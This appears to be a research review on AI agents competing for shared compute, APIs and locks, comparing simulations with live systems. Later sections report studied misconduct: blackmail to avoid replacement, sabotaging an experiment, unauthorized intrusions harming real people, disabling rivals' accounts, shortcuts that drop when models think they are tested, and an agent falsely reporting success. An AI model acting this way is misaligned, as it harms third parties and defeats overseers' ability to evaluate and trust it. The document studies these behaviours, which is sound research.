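Huang and colleagues built their arena to find out whether AI agents can train useful models, but the agents also had to share a cluster of 64 GPUs. Each agent had a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours and could hold up to 16 GPUs at once, eight of which the scheduler could take back at any time. Even without those eight, the agents' combined limits came to 80 GPUs, more than the cluster had.

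Over six days the cluster could supply at most 9,216 GPU-hours, less than the ten budgets combined. The agents ran 5,391 jobs and used 6,905 GPU-hours, about 75% of that maximum. Huang and colleagues report that memory errors, storage quotas, job limits and queues took up much of the agents' time. Only the queues clearly come from sharing, since an agent working alone would also have hit its own storage quota, for example.

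An agent's share of the cluster was a poor predictor of how well it did. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and used 19 GPU-hours, but people rated the model it trained above those trained by Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which each used about 1,000. Gemini would appear badly deprived under Jain's fairness index calculated on GPU-hours. It left 981 GPU-hours of its budget unused, but there is no sign that it stopped early to help the others.

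The agents competed in the evaluation, though each agent's assigned task was to train the strongest model it could rather than to beat the others. Huang and colleagues had no comparison group in which each agent had its own cluster, so we can't tell from the run how much the queues changed the agents' decisions or results. The quotas and the scheduler made waiting likely whatever the models did.

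### When the scaffold or the machine is to blame

A real shortage of API access prompted the work on HiveMind. On 15 April 2026, eleven Claude Code agents sharing one Anthropic API key and one network proxy were writing scripts to demonstrate security flaws. Connection errors stopped three of them after each had used about 45,000 tokens, and the other eight finished.

All 11 agents worked for the same owner, and none gained from another's failure. The models also didn't choose to crowd the service. The agents all started together, and only their scaffolds could respond to a lost connection. *HiveMind* states that all 11 would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart. That is plausible, but there was no second run with staggered starts.

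A re-creation of the incident with scripted agents was harsher than the original, with eight of 11 agents failing instead of three, but it still helps to identify the cause. No agents failed with the complete scheduler, but seven failed when it ran without automatic retries. In another test of the same scenario, two agents failed even with the complete scheduler, so the results of single runs are imprecise. When ten agents called a real model on a local server that queued requests instead of refusing them, all ten finished with or without the scheduler.

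Contention can also harm an agent that gets every resource it requests. An agent trying to speed up code may time several versions and keep the fastest. If another agent's job slows the machine during one timing, the first agent may discard the best version. Li and colleagues compared agents' benchmark scores when each agent had reserved resources and when more resources had been allocated than the machine had. Some scores rose and others fell, though ordinary variation between runs could also cause such changes.

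*ToolSched* (2026) warns that agents in separate containers, unaware of one another, may worsen a resource shortage by repeatedly retrying commands that failed because of it. Counting these retries on a shared machine would be a simple way to test this.

### Cursor's locks

The most detailed accounts of agents interfering with each other come from people who were trying to build software. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, ran hundreds of agents at once on single projects, one of which was an attempt to write a web browser from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how the company's first design failed.

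The agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file. Each agent was supposed to lock the file, see what the others were doing, claim a task and release the lock. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Others crashed while holding it, tried to take a lock they already had, or edited the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later account by Lin, puts their output at that of one to three agents.

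If each task requires the lock for a fraction h of the time an agent would need to do it alone, a group of any size can work at most 1/h times as fast as one agent. The group worked as fast as two or three agents, so if the lock was the only bottleneck, each task held it for a third to half of the working time. Writing a line in a file to claim a task should take a tiny fraction of that.

The scaffold caused congestion by making every agent queue for the same file, and the models added to it by slowing the queue. Lin reports that more prompting didn't help. An ordinary program that took the lock, wrote the claim and released the lock at once would have removed most of the opportunity for error.

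Newer models still have trouble sharing systems. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 600 computer tasks involving conflicts with other agents. Even the leading models failed more than 58% of the closing steps, often because they forgot to release a shared lock or hand over a task. However, the other agents were generated as part of the scenario, so these failures didn't delay any real agents.

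Cursor next let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The company then split the agents into planners, which divided up the project, and workers, which each did one task in their own copy of the code without communicating with other workers. The final version peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

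Another bottleneck was the agent that combined everyone's work. It held up hundreds of workers, so Cursor removed it. When every commit had to be free of errors, many agents rushed to fix the same mistake and interfered with each other's changes. After Cursor limited the agents' memory use, the disk became the bottleneck, because hundreds of agents were compiling a large project at once. In a later run, the agents had split the project into many smaller packages. That run spent far less time compiling and had several times the throughput. The structure of the code can therefore affect contention as much as the agents' behavior does.

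All these agents shared a goal, and there was no control group. Cursor also changed its models, prompts and organization as it went, so the improvement can't be credited to the planners alone. In a talk listed in Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), two Cursor engineers explain that agents working on users' own computers "compete for your machine's resources" and that Cursor eventually removed this contention by giving each agent a separate virtual machine.

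### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Locks worked better in a project described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026). Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents had no leader and couldn't message each other.

An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, which stored the code, forced the second to choose another. After claiming a task, each agent worked in its own container, merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted the text file. Two agents often changed the same lines, but the agents usually resolved these merge conflicts.

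Cursor's agents all needed the same lock. Each of Carlini's locks covered a single task, so a lock that an agent failed to release could hold up only that task. This difference may explain much of why Cursor's system stalled and Carlini's didn't, although the models and projects also differed.

Carlini's agents could at first work on different failing tests or different small programs, but compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

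Carlini solved this by changing the test to compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new one. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had handled, and further tests could narrow it down. Different agents now found different bugs and could work in parallel again. After nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in API costs, the agents had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux.

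The agents had a common goal, and the only comparison is between their work before and after the new test. They duplicated work because they had run short of separate tasks, and changing the test fixed this. The duplication is therefore better evidence about the environment than about the model's willingness to share. The model did cause a less visible form of duplication by often writing new code for functions that already existed. Carlini assigned one agent to find and merge the copies.

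### One agent or two

Neither Cursor nor Carlini measured how well a single agent would have done the same work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with two on 652 tasks created from 12 open-source software projects. Each task consists of two features that are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. Either a single agent writes both features, or two agents write one each in separate containers and can message each other at any time. The experimenters then merge the two agents' changes and test both features.

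The table shows the share of tasks completed by the two strongest of the five models.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writes both features | 48.3% | 47.1% |
| Two agents with messages | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Two agents without messages | 27.9% | 27.3% |
| Two agents with messages, ordinary merge only | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| Two agents without messages, ordinary merge only | 13.9% | 12.3% |

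The last two rows count only tasks that passed after an ordinary merge. For the other two-agent results, Khatua and colleagues also tried keeping both agents' versions of conflicting passages, then used a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts.

These rows separate conflicts over shared code from other coordination failures. With an ordinary merge, messages improved results by 6.5 points for GPT-5 and 4.4 for Claude, because agents told each other which lines they were editing. When the more forgiving procedure resolved overlapping edits, messages made no significant difference. Both models' completion rates were still about 20 percentage points lower than with one agent working alone, so conflicting edits can't be the main reason for the gap.

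In one failed task, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values that their code had to share. Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures and assigned each a cause. In 42%, one agent had clearly announced its plans and the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as a question that nobody answered.

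The comparison with a single agent measures more than coordination. The single agent reads both feature descriptions, while each agent in a pair sees only its own. Paired agents also can't inspect each other's work before the merge, so when one claims to have added a check at line 100, the other can't verify it. Some of the loss may therefore come from the experimenters' choices to divide the information and isolate the agents.

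On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent brings an extra feature that has to work. Independent agents with the same success rate per feature would succeed on about 57% of tasks in groups of three and 47% in groups of four. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

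In CooperBench, each agent had its own machine with ample resources, so nothing ran out. The agents' goals were compatible, and if their changes could not be merged, both failed.

The models in CooperBench date from 2025, and later ones handle shared code differently. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based game in a shared code repository. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that were merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Groups of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. Other prompts, including one that appointed a chief executive, had little effect, so the model seems to have mattered more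 than the instructions.

As in DPBench, copies of one model made identical choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work in the repository.

### Why waste is not selfishness

When agents share a goal, waste such as a lock that an agent never released or a fix that it overwrote is evidence about how well the agents coordinate, not about whether they are selfish.

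If 16 agents that want to fix 16 bugs all work on the same one, they fix one bug in the time they could have fixed 16. If one agent moves to another bug, the group fixes two, and that agent is also better off because it wants what the group wants. In the congestion game with ten agents, by contrast, an agent that cut its requests alone got less than before, so a selfish agent had a reason to keep flooding the service. No agent in the compiler project had such a reason to duplicate work, so the duplication must have had another cause, such as missing information, similar reasoning or a task that the agents could not divide.

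The agents at Cursor that avoided difficult tasks also had no private payoff to protect, unlike employees who might avoid such tasks out of fear for their reputations.

A model may not pursue the goal it was given. For example, an agent might treat its own subtask as all that matters and keep a lock until it has finished. Telling the agent that others are waiting would help rule out the possibility that it didn't know, but an agent that still keeps the lock may not understand what a lock does.

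An experiment on selfishness has to give agents separate but compatible interests. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) does this with two agents that share a workspace but have separate tasks and no common reward. One agent needs access to files that belong to the other, but giving access doesn't reduce what the owner has. A similar design with a limited number of requests or GPU-hours would come closer to a test of sharing.

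### Email accounts and endless conversations

Agents can also use up resources without competing for them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

One researcher tried four times to trap agents in an endless loop. In the first attempt, the researcher asked an agent to watch for changed files until nothing changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then altered the task so that each check changed the file, and the agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported success. In the third attempt, an agent was confused for six minutes and mistook its own messages for those of another copy of itself. Finally, the researcher told two agents to answer each other's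 messages, and their exchange lasted at least nine days.

That conversation used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day. The three coding agents that died in the HiveMind incident together used more than twice as many as the whole conversation. The background programs matter more to anyone running a shared machine, because they keep using resources long after the agent has moved on to other work. Here each agent had its own machine, so the programs took no resources from the other agents.

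In another case, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations, then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, until the mail server ran out of capacity and stopped working. The researcher's emails had filled the server, while the agents had kept ever-growing records of the conversations without warning their owner about the storage.

The agents did not have opposed goals or compete with each other in either case, and there was no control condition. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not aim to measure how often they do. The cause is also easy to misjudge. In an earlier incident, an owner shut down an agent that seemed to be stuck in an infinite conversation, but a person had been prompting it every few messages.

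The AI Village is a long-running public experiment by AI Digest in which agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity or building websites, usually together. Each agent has its own internet-connected computer rather than sharing one, and they talk in a group chat (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). They also have email and Google Docs (Kozobarich, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*).

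AI Digest's history of the project from April to November 2025 mentions corrupted documents, duplicate folders and a form that only one agent could open. It contains no clear case in which one agent's use of a scarce resource left less for another. Even in a contest to make the most profit from selling merchandise, which Claude Opus 4 won with $126, each agent ran its own store.

A language model wrote the summaries in that history and may have left things out. The agents' own complaints are also unreliable, since 48% of the bugs they reported in one week could not be reproduced. Binksmith has made more than a year of the agents' records available to researchers, who could search them for cases missing from the summaries.

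## Whether live contention produces different dynamics

Agents on working systems have flooded a job queue and locked each other out of a server. These incidents alone don't show that real contention changed the agents' behaviour, because they might have done much the same in a text version. Researchers have run far more experiments in text and simulation than on live systems, and those results give a rough baseline for judging whether live contention makes a difference.

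### Fish, bars and coin flips

Several later studies reuse GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a language model catch fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month every agent privately chooses its catch, the program removes the fish and announces each agent's catch, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently.

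If the five agents take 10 tons each a month, the lake refills completely, and each agent gets 120 tons over the 12-month run. If they empty it in the first month, each gets 20 tons and nothing afterwards. Most language models of the time came close to the second outcome. In the main results, eight of the 13 models kept the resource going for less than two months on average. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full year in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%).

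The models tested by Piatti and colleagues seem to have overused the shared resource largely because they couldn't work out the consequences of their catch, rather than out of greed. When asked outside a group how much to take, they chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. A model's score on that test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long its groups lasted. Adding a sentence warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount made the resource last four months longer on average. Overuse rose by 22% when the agents couldn't talk to each other. Newer models calculate far better, so the 2024 survival rates are mainly of historical interest.

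Later work keeps the lake and changes the agents or the rules. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) again uses five copies of one model, while *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses groups of three and five agents with newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the monthly discussion, which makes the game more like a shared server, where traffic doesn't pause for users to talk.

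Other experiments are based on the El Farol bar problem, in which people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too full. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, simulated this on a grid. Twenty GPT-4o agents moved around, talked to others nearby, and entered or left the bar as they liked. The prompt gave them no task and didn't state the bar's capacity. Agents inside the bar read that it was crowded when at least 12 agents were there, and comfortable otherwise.

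In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12, so the bar stayed uncomfortable even though a few departures would have made it pleasant for everyone left inside. Crowding did make agents more likely to leave. Those inside stayed put 76.5% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) kept closer to the original problem. Three or four agents shared a resource with room for one or two, and their prompts stated both numbers. An agent gained a point for going when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. Larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%, though the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. If each agent had gone at random, with a probability equal to the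 number of places divided by the number of agents, they would have overloaded it in 26% of rounds with three agents and one place, or 31% with four agents and two places.

That coin is a demanding standard because it serves the group, while each agent was prompted to maximize its own score. If three self-interested players share one place and all use the same strategy, then in equilibrium each goes half the time, and they overload the resource in 50% of rounds. With four players and two places, they overload it in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as badly as self-interested players would, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

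In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) hid the capacity from the models. Seven agents ran models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, each with at most 410 million parameters. Each round, a model received only a list of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,". The program used the model's probabilities for the next digit to calculate the chance that demand would fit within the capacity. It then tossed a weighted coin to decide whether the agent would try to use the resource. "Followers" tended to try when their model predicted that demand would fit, and "anti-followers" tended to do the opposite. In some versions the agents' dispositions shifted as they won or lost, and in the most elaborate version they also formed groups.

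The more elaborate populations overloaded the resource more often than independent coin flips would when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, and less often when there was room for more. With room for one of the seven agents, the most elaborate population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, while coin flips with a probability of 1/7 would do so in 26%. With room for five, the elaborate populations almost never overloaded it, while coin flips with a probability of 5/7 would do so in 36% of rounds.

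Much of this follows from the coin rule and not from the language models' decisions. If every model gives a 10% chance that demand will fit, a full follower tries with probability 10% and a full anti-follower with probability 90%. Three full anti-followers would then overload a resource with one place 97% of the time. The experiment is better evidence about populations with opposed habits than about how a capable model responds to scarcity.

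| Study | What the agents know about the limit | What happens when they exceed it | Level of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | The prompt explains how the stock grows and collapses | The stock shrinks and may collapse | Coded simulator |
| Takata and colleagues | Agents in the bar read whether it is crowded | The bar becomes uncomfortable | Coded simulator |
| Mori and Johnson | The prompt states the capacity and the number of players | Everyone who went loses a point | Described game, many rounds |
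| Johnson | Models see past demand but never the capacity | Everyone who tried loses a point | Coded simulator |

The resource in Johnson's testbed exists only as a capacity number in the program, although Johnson describes the agents as competing for real resources. Without the scoring code, no agent's attempt would take anything from another. Johnson calls tests on physical devices a natural next step.

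### Who loses when a resource is full

In both of the scored bar games, everyone who tries to use an overloaded resource loses. Many real allocators still serve some requests when overloaded. If seven agents send requests to a rate limiter that admits one per round, one request succeeds and six fail. In Johnson's most crowded condition, such a limiter would have served an agent in every overloaded round, so almost none of the capacity would have been wasted, even though the overload rate would still have been 91.5%.

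In that condition, followers in the most elaborate population won 84.2% of rounds, which Johnson presents as individual success amid collective failure. But only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so at least about nine-tenths of those wins came from staying away while others overloaded the resource. Those rounds would not look like wins on a real server, where an agent that stays away gets nothing done.

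Some real systems resemble the bar. When rejected requests count toward the limit, as they do at OpenAI, a crowd of agents can use up the limit on rejected requests and lock itself out. An experimenter predicting a live run from a simulation therefore has to copy the allocator's rule before considering the agents' psychology. If the rule is wrong, the simulation will be wrong even if the agents behave identically in both settings, though the fix may take only a few lines of code.

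### Learning about scarcity from experience

Even when the rules match, an agent on a live service may behave differently from one in a described game because it has to discover the shortage for itself. Psychologists call the corresponding difference in people the description-experience gap. Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004 that people who read the odds of a gamble tend to act as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, while people who learn the odds by sampling tend to act as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are.

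Part of the reason is that small samples often miss rare events. If a service has an independent 5% chance of refusing requests each minute, an agent that uses it for 20 minutes has a 36% chance of never encountering a refusal. An agent whose prompt states the 5% rate has that information even if it never encounters one.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 language models on a similar contrast. Each model chose between two gambles. In one condition, the prompt stated the odds, for example a 70% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. In the other, it listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. All the models chose somewhat differently when they saw a list. The difference was modest for models trained to reason mathematically, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and large for conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat.

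The lists made leading models less likely to choose the gamble with the higher average payoff, but made 360 human participants slightly more likely to choose it. Researchers therefore can't assume that agents on a live service will make the same errors as people.

Some of the gap may also come from sampling error. In Ge and colleagues' example, the list contains 15 payoffs of $100 in 20 trials, which suggests a 75% chance of the payoff rather than the true 70%. A 20-trial sample from a 70% gamble typically misses the true rate by about ten percentage points, so a model that relies on the sample may be reasoning correctly about slightly different odds.

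Reading a list is also easier than learning from a live service. Ge and colleagues deliberately printed the histories because letting models interact with an environment would have introduced other differences. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, instead studied repeated choices, where a model learns from the results of its own decisions, so its choices determine what it can learn. For example, an agent that leaves a busy server after two refusals won't find out if that server recovers.

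In a group, separate experience could change the dynamics as well as the average choice. If ten copies of a model each use a service for 20 minutes at different times, instead of all reading the same description of it, they will have different histories. In the example above, about four of them would never have seen a refusal. These differences should make the copies less likely to all rush to the same server. Takata and colleagues saw something like this in their simulation. All 20 agents ran on one model and began without memories, yet some stayed outside the bar until the end, and one repeatedly left it to make room for others.

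An outage that hits every agent at once would instead make them behave more alike, because they would all learn the same thing at the same time. The effect of experience therefore depends on how much of it the agents share. If they all receive the same load report, as Johnson's agents all received the same demand figures, acting on experience need not make their behavior more diverse.

None of this requires a real resource. Takata's agents learned about crowding inside a coded simulator, and Johnson never told the models the capacity. An experimenter can remove the stated limit from any simulator and let agents discover it. If their behaviour changes, the missing information caused the change. Real contention has an effect of its own only if agents still behave differently under it than in a simulator that gives them the same experience.

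### Recognizing a familiar game

Language models are trained on a great deal of game theory. When a prompt describes a lake, five fishermen and a fish stock that doubles each month, a model may recognize a standard problem and recall the recommended answer. A failed request in the middle of a programming task is a weaker cue that the model faces the same kind of problem.

The evidence that recognition matters is weak. In GovSim, the lake, a shared pasture and a polluted river all follow the same arithmetic, but models did better with the lake. That fits the idea that they recognized the most familiar version. Piatti and colleagues suggest instead that the lake scenario is easier because it involves one quantity, while the others require a model to relate two, such as sheep and grass. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

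Takata and colleagues changed the prompt more directly, shortening "El Farol Bar" to "Bar", but this did not fundamentally change the agents' behavior. However, they specified no payoff and did not ask the agents for a strategy, so a model that recognized the name would have had little reason to use the textbook solution. The same change might matter more in Mori and Johnson's version, where the prompt includes the scoring rules.

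Rate limits are also covered in models' training data, so an agent that receives error 429 may follow the standard advice on when to retry. Moving from text to a live API may therefore replace one familiar problem with another. The live version could produce better coordination than the game, because the standard advice includes a random delay, which would keep copies of a model from retrying at the same time. An experimenter could test this by running the same simulator with standard error codes and with invented ones.

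### Believing that the situation is real

A third possible reason is that agents behave differently when they think their actions have real consequences. The best-known evidence comes from a blackmail scenario in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which a model acting as a fictional company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one variant, the prompt told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

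| What the model stated | Share of 500 samples | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |

In the other 13.8% of samples, the model didn't take a clear position on whether the situation was real. The gap is large, but the experimenters did not assign these beliefs, so whatever led the model to call the situation real may also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

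A small test on a newer model avoids the first problem because the experimenter controlled the information. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and centred on one main task, and peralice calls the findings tentative, but they do show that a statement about testing can change what a current model does.

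Models that suspect they are being evaluated do not always behave better. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in a simulated AI laboratory and gave them reason to object to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in an evaluation, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. These samples are too small to show a difference in either direction.

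Current models often consider whether they are being evaluated. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, an account of its tests on unreleased models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those findings, in 96% of runs in one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was, or how often it acted on that conclusion.

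Anthropic's report on the same model includes a measure closer to action. Reviewers with access to the model's internal workings judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that this measure doesn't show which way the choices changed or by how much.

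It is hard to predict whether an agent that suspects a test will take more or less of a shared resource, because it may hold either of two beliefs. It may take less if it thinks an examiner is watching, or more if it thinks the other users are simulated and nobody would suffer. In Vending-Bench Arena, Fable 5 used the second kind of reasoning to skip a payment. Asking only whether the agent thought it was in a test would not distinguish the two beliefs.

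### Real consequences that a model thinks are fake

Using a live resource doesn't guarantee that agents believe it is real. In AISI's July 2026 cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI deliberately left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations.

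In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident using simulated copies of the test. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so a belief that they were simulated can't fully explain those attacks. The model's claim that everyone was simulated may have been an excuse.

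Prompts can also make models falsely believe they are in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The prompts had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

In the blackmail experiment, by contrast, everything was fictional, but Claude Opus 4 called about a fifth of the samples real. A researcher comparing a simulator with a live service could therefore be wrong to assume that agents will think the simulator is fake, and wrong to assume that they will think the live service is real.

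To measure the effect of agents' beliefs about the other users, an experimenter would have to vary those beliefs separately from whether the resource is real. One design uses a simulator and a working server with the same capacity. In each environment, half the agents read that the other users are people with jobs to finish, and half read that they are scripts. If the prompt changes how much agents take and the environment doesn't, belief matters and physical scarcity adds nothing. The design involves lying to some of the agents, and a model that suspects a lie may ignore the prompt.

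Whether an agent believes its situation is real may also matter less for ordinary scarcity than for blackmail. An agent that needs a search result to write its report gains nothing by deciding that the search service is fake, because it still can't finish the report without the result. Its belief could change how much weight it gives to what other users report. The effect would then be larger in groups that already have reason to hold back for one another, and small among agents that know of no other users.

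### The case for a good simulator

A language model has access to a server only through what the scaffold passes to it. If a simulator returned the same messages with the same delays and gave every action the same visible results, the model would have no basis for behaving differently. Any difference between a live run and its simulation must therefore come from something the simulator failed to reproduce. On this view, physical scarcity affects the model only through the many details of what the scaffold passes to it.

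Many of those details may cancel out in the total load. If two agents swap places in a queue, their individual results change but the total load doesn't. If incentives mostly determine how many agents use each resource, a simulator that models the incentives correctly could predict the total load even if it is wrong about every individual agent.

Internet congestion control is a useful test case for this argument because its mathematical models can be checked on real networks. Every sender on a shared link runs an algorithm that sets its transmission rate. Two widely used algorithms are CUBIC, which slows down mainly when packets are lost, and BBR, which estimates how much data the link can carry. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) analyzes what happens when they compete.

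Suppose ten senders share a link that carries 100 megabits a second, and each owner picks the algorithm, BBR or CUBIC, that gives its sender more bandwidth. Suppose also that the BBR senders as a group always get 35 megabits a second, however many there are, and the CUBIC senders share the other 65.

| Senders using BBR | Each BBR sender gets | Each CUBIC sender gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 7.2 |
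| 2 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 10.8 |

The game predicts a mix of three BBR senders and seven CUBIC senders, because no sender gains by switching from that mix. With two BBR senders, a CUBIC sender raises its rate from 8.1 to 11.7 by switching to BBR. With four, a BBR sender raises its rate from 8.8 to 9.3 by switching to CUBIC.

An engineer can check the table by running each mix on a real link and measuring the rates. If the BBR group gets 45 megabits, the predicted mix becomes four and six, so a ten-megabit error in the simulator changes the predicted mix by only one sender. Defenders of simulation have this sort of robustness in mind.

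But the measurements in this example test only half of the prediction. They show how well senders would do under each mix of algorithms. The engineer decides which algorithm each sender runs, so the measurements don't show whether owners would switch to one that served them better. CUBIC and BBR are also fixed programs that follow the same rules on a simulated link as on a real one. A language model's rule for responding to congestion isn't written down anywhere, and it can change with the wording of an error message. Success in predicting network algorithms is therefore good evidence that a simulator can reproduce the resource's behavior, but weaker evidence that it can reproduce the behavior of language-model agents.

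The argument for simulation also depends on the simulator offering every action that matters. Agents in Anthropic's experiments wrote programs to flood the job queue and disabled rivals' accounts on the shared server. A game in which each agent names a number between 0 and 12 allows neither action. A richer simulator could allow both, for example by giving agents a realistic command line, but its designer would have to anticipate how agents might use it. With a working system, the designer doesn't have to anticipate this, because any command the system can execute has its normal effects.

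### What the evidence supports so far

None of the studies above tests the same agents on the same allocation problem both in text and on a live resource. Some of the differences they suggest are much better supported than others.

| Possible difference | Status | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on working systems take actions that a game with a fixed menu excludes | Demonstrated | Already observed; how often it happens is unknown |
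| The way agents learn the odds changes their choices | Demonstrated for gambles, inferred for shared resources | A simulator with the limit stated in half the runs |
| Information about testing changes behaviour | Demonstrated for one model on one main task, inferred for sharing | The same shared task with and without a line about testing |
| Separate experience makes copies of a model less synchronized | Inferred | Identical agents with shared or private histories |
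| Agents do worse in a game they don't recognize | Conjecture | One simulator with familiar and invented vocabulary |
| Real scarcity changes group behaviour when the simulator matches everything the agents can see and do | Conjecture | The full comparison, from text to live resource |

Most of these tests need only a simulator, so an experimenter can run them before paying for a live service. They would also make the final comparison easier to interpret. Suppose that groups collapse in 30% of runs of a simple text game and 60% of runs on a live API. If hiding the limit in the simulator raises its collapse rate to 50%, and letting agents write their own programs raises it to 58%, those two changes account for nearly all of the difference. If the rate stays near 30% after both changes, the simulator is missing something important, and the experimenter can look for it in the logs of the live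 runs.

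## Noise, isolation and expense

If agents behave differently on a live service than in a simulation of it, the simulator may have left out something important, or the difference may come from a temporary condition such as a slow network. Experimenters have less control with each step toward a live resource, so more of these temporary conditions could explain the result.

| Step | What the experimenter gives up |
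|---|---|
| Described game to coded simulator | Knowing in advance everything an agent will read, since that depends on which tools it calls |
| Coded simulator to emulated resource | Exact repetition, since programs and networks take slightly different times in each run |
| Emulated resource to live resource | Knowing the capacity at any moment and keeping it constant |

Even a described game has some noise, because a model's replies vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), collected 60,000 agent runs on a set of real software bugs, using three models and two scaffolds. A score based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness in a model's choice of words. These agents ran real programs,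 so some of the variation may have come from the machines.

### Sources of noise

Once agents share working equipment, several other things can change a result and look like an effect of the agents' behavior.

| Source | What the experimenter might see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outside traffic | Goodput falls every afternoon | Run a steady scripted load before and after each run |
| Provider throttling | Speed drops after a certain amount of use | Let one scripted client use the same amount alone |
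| Hardware differences | One arm is faster throughout | Assign machines to arms at random |
| Caching | Later runs go better than earlier ones | Clear the caches, or fill them before every run |
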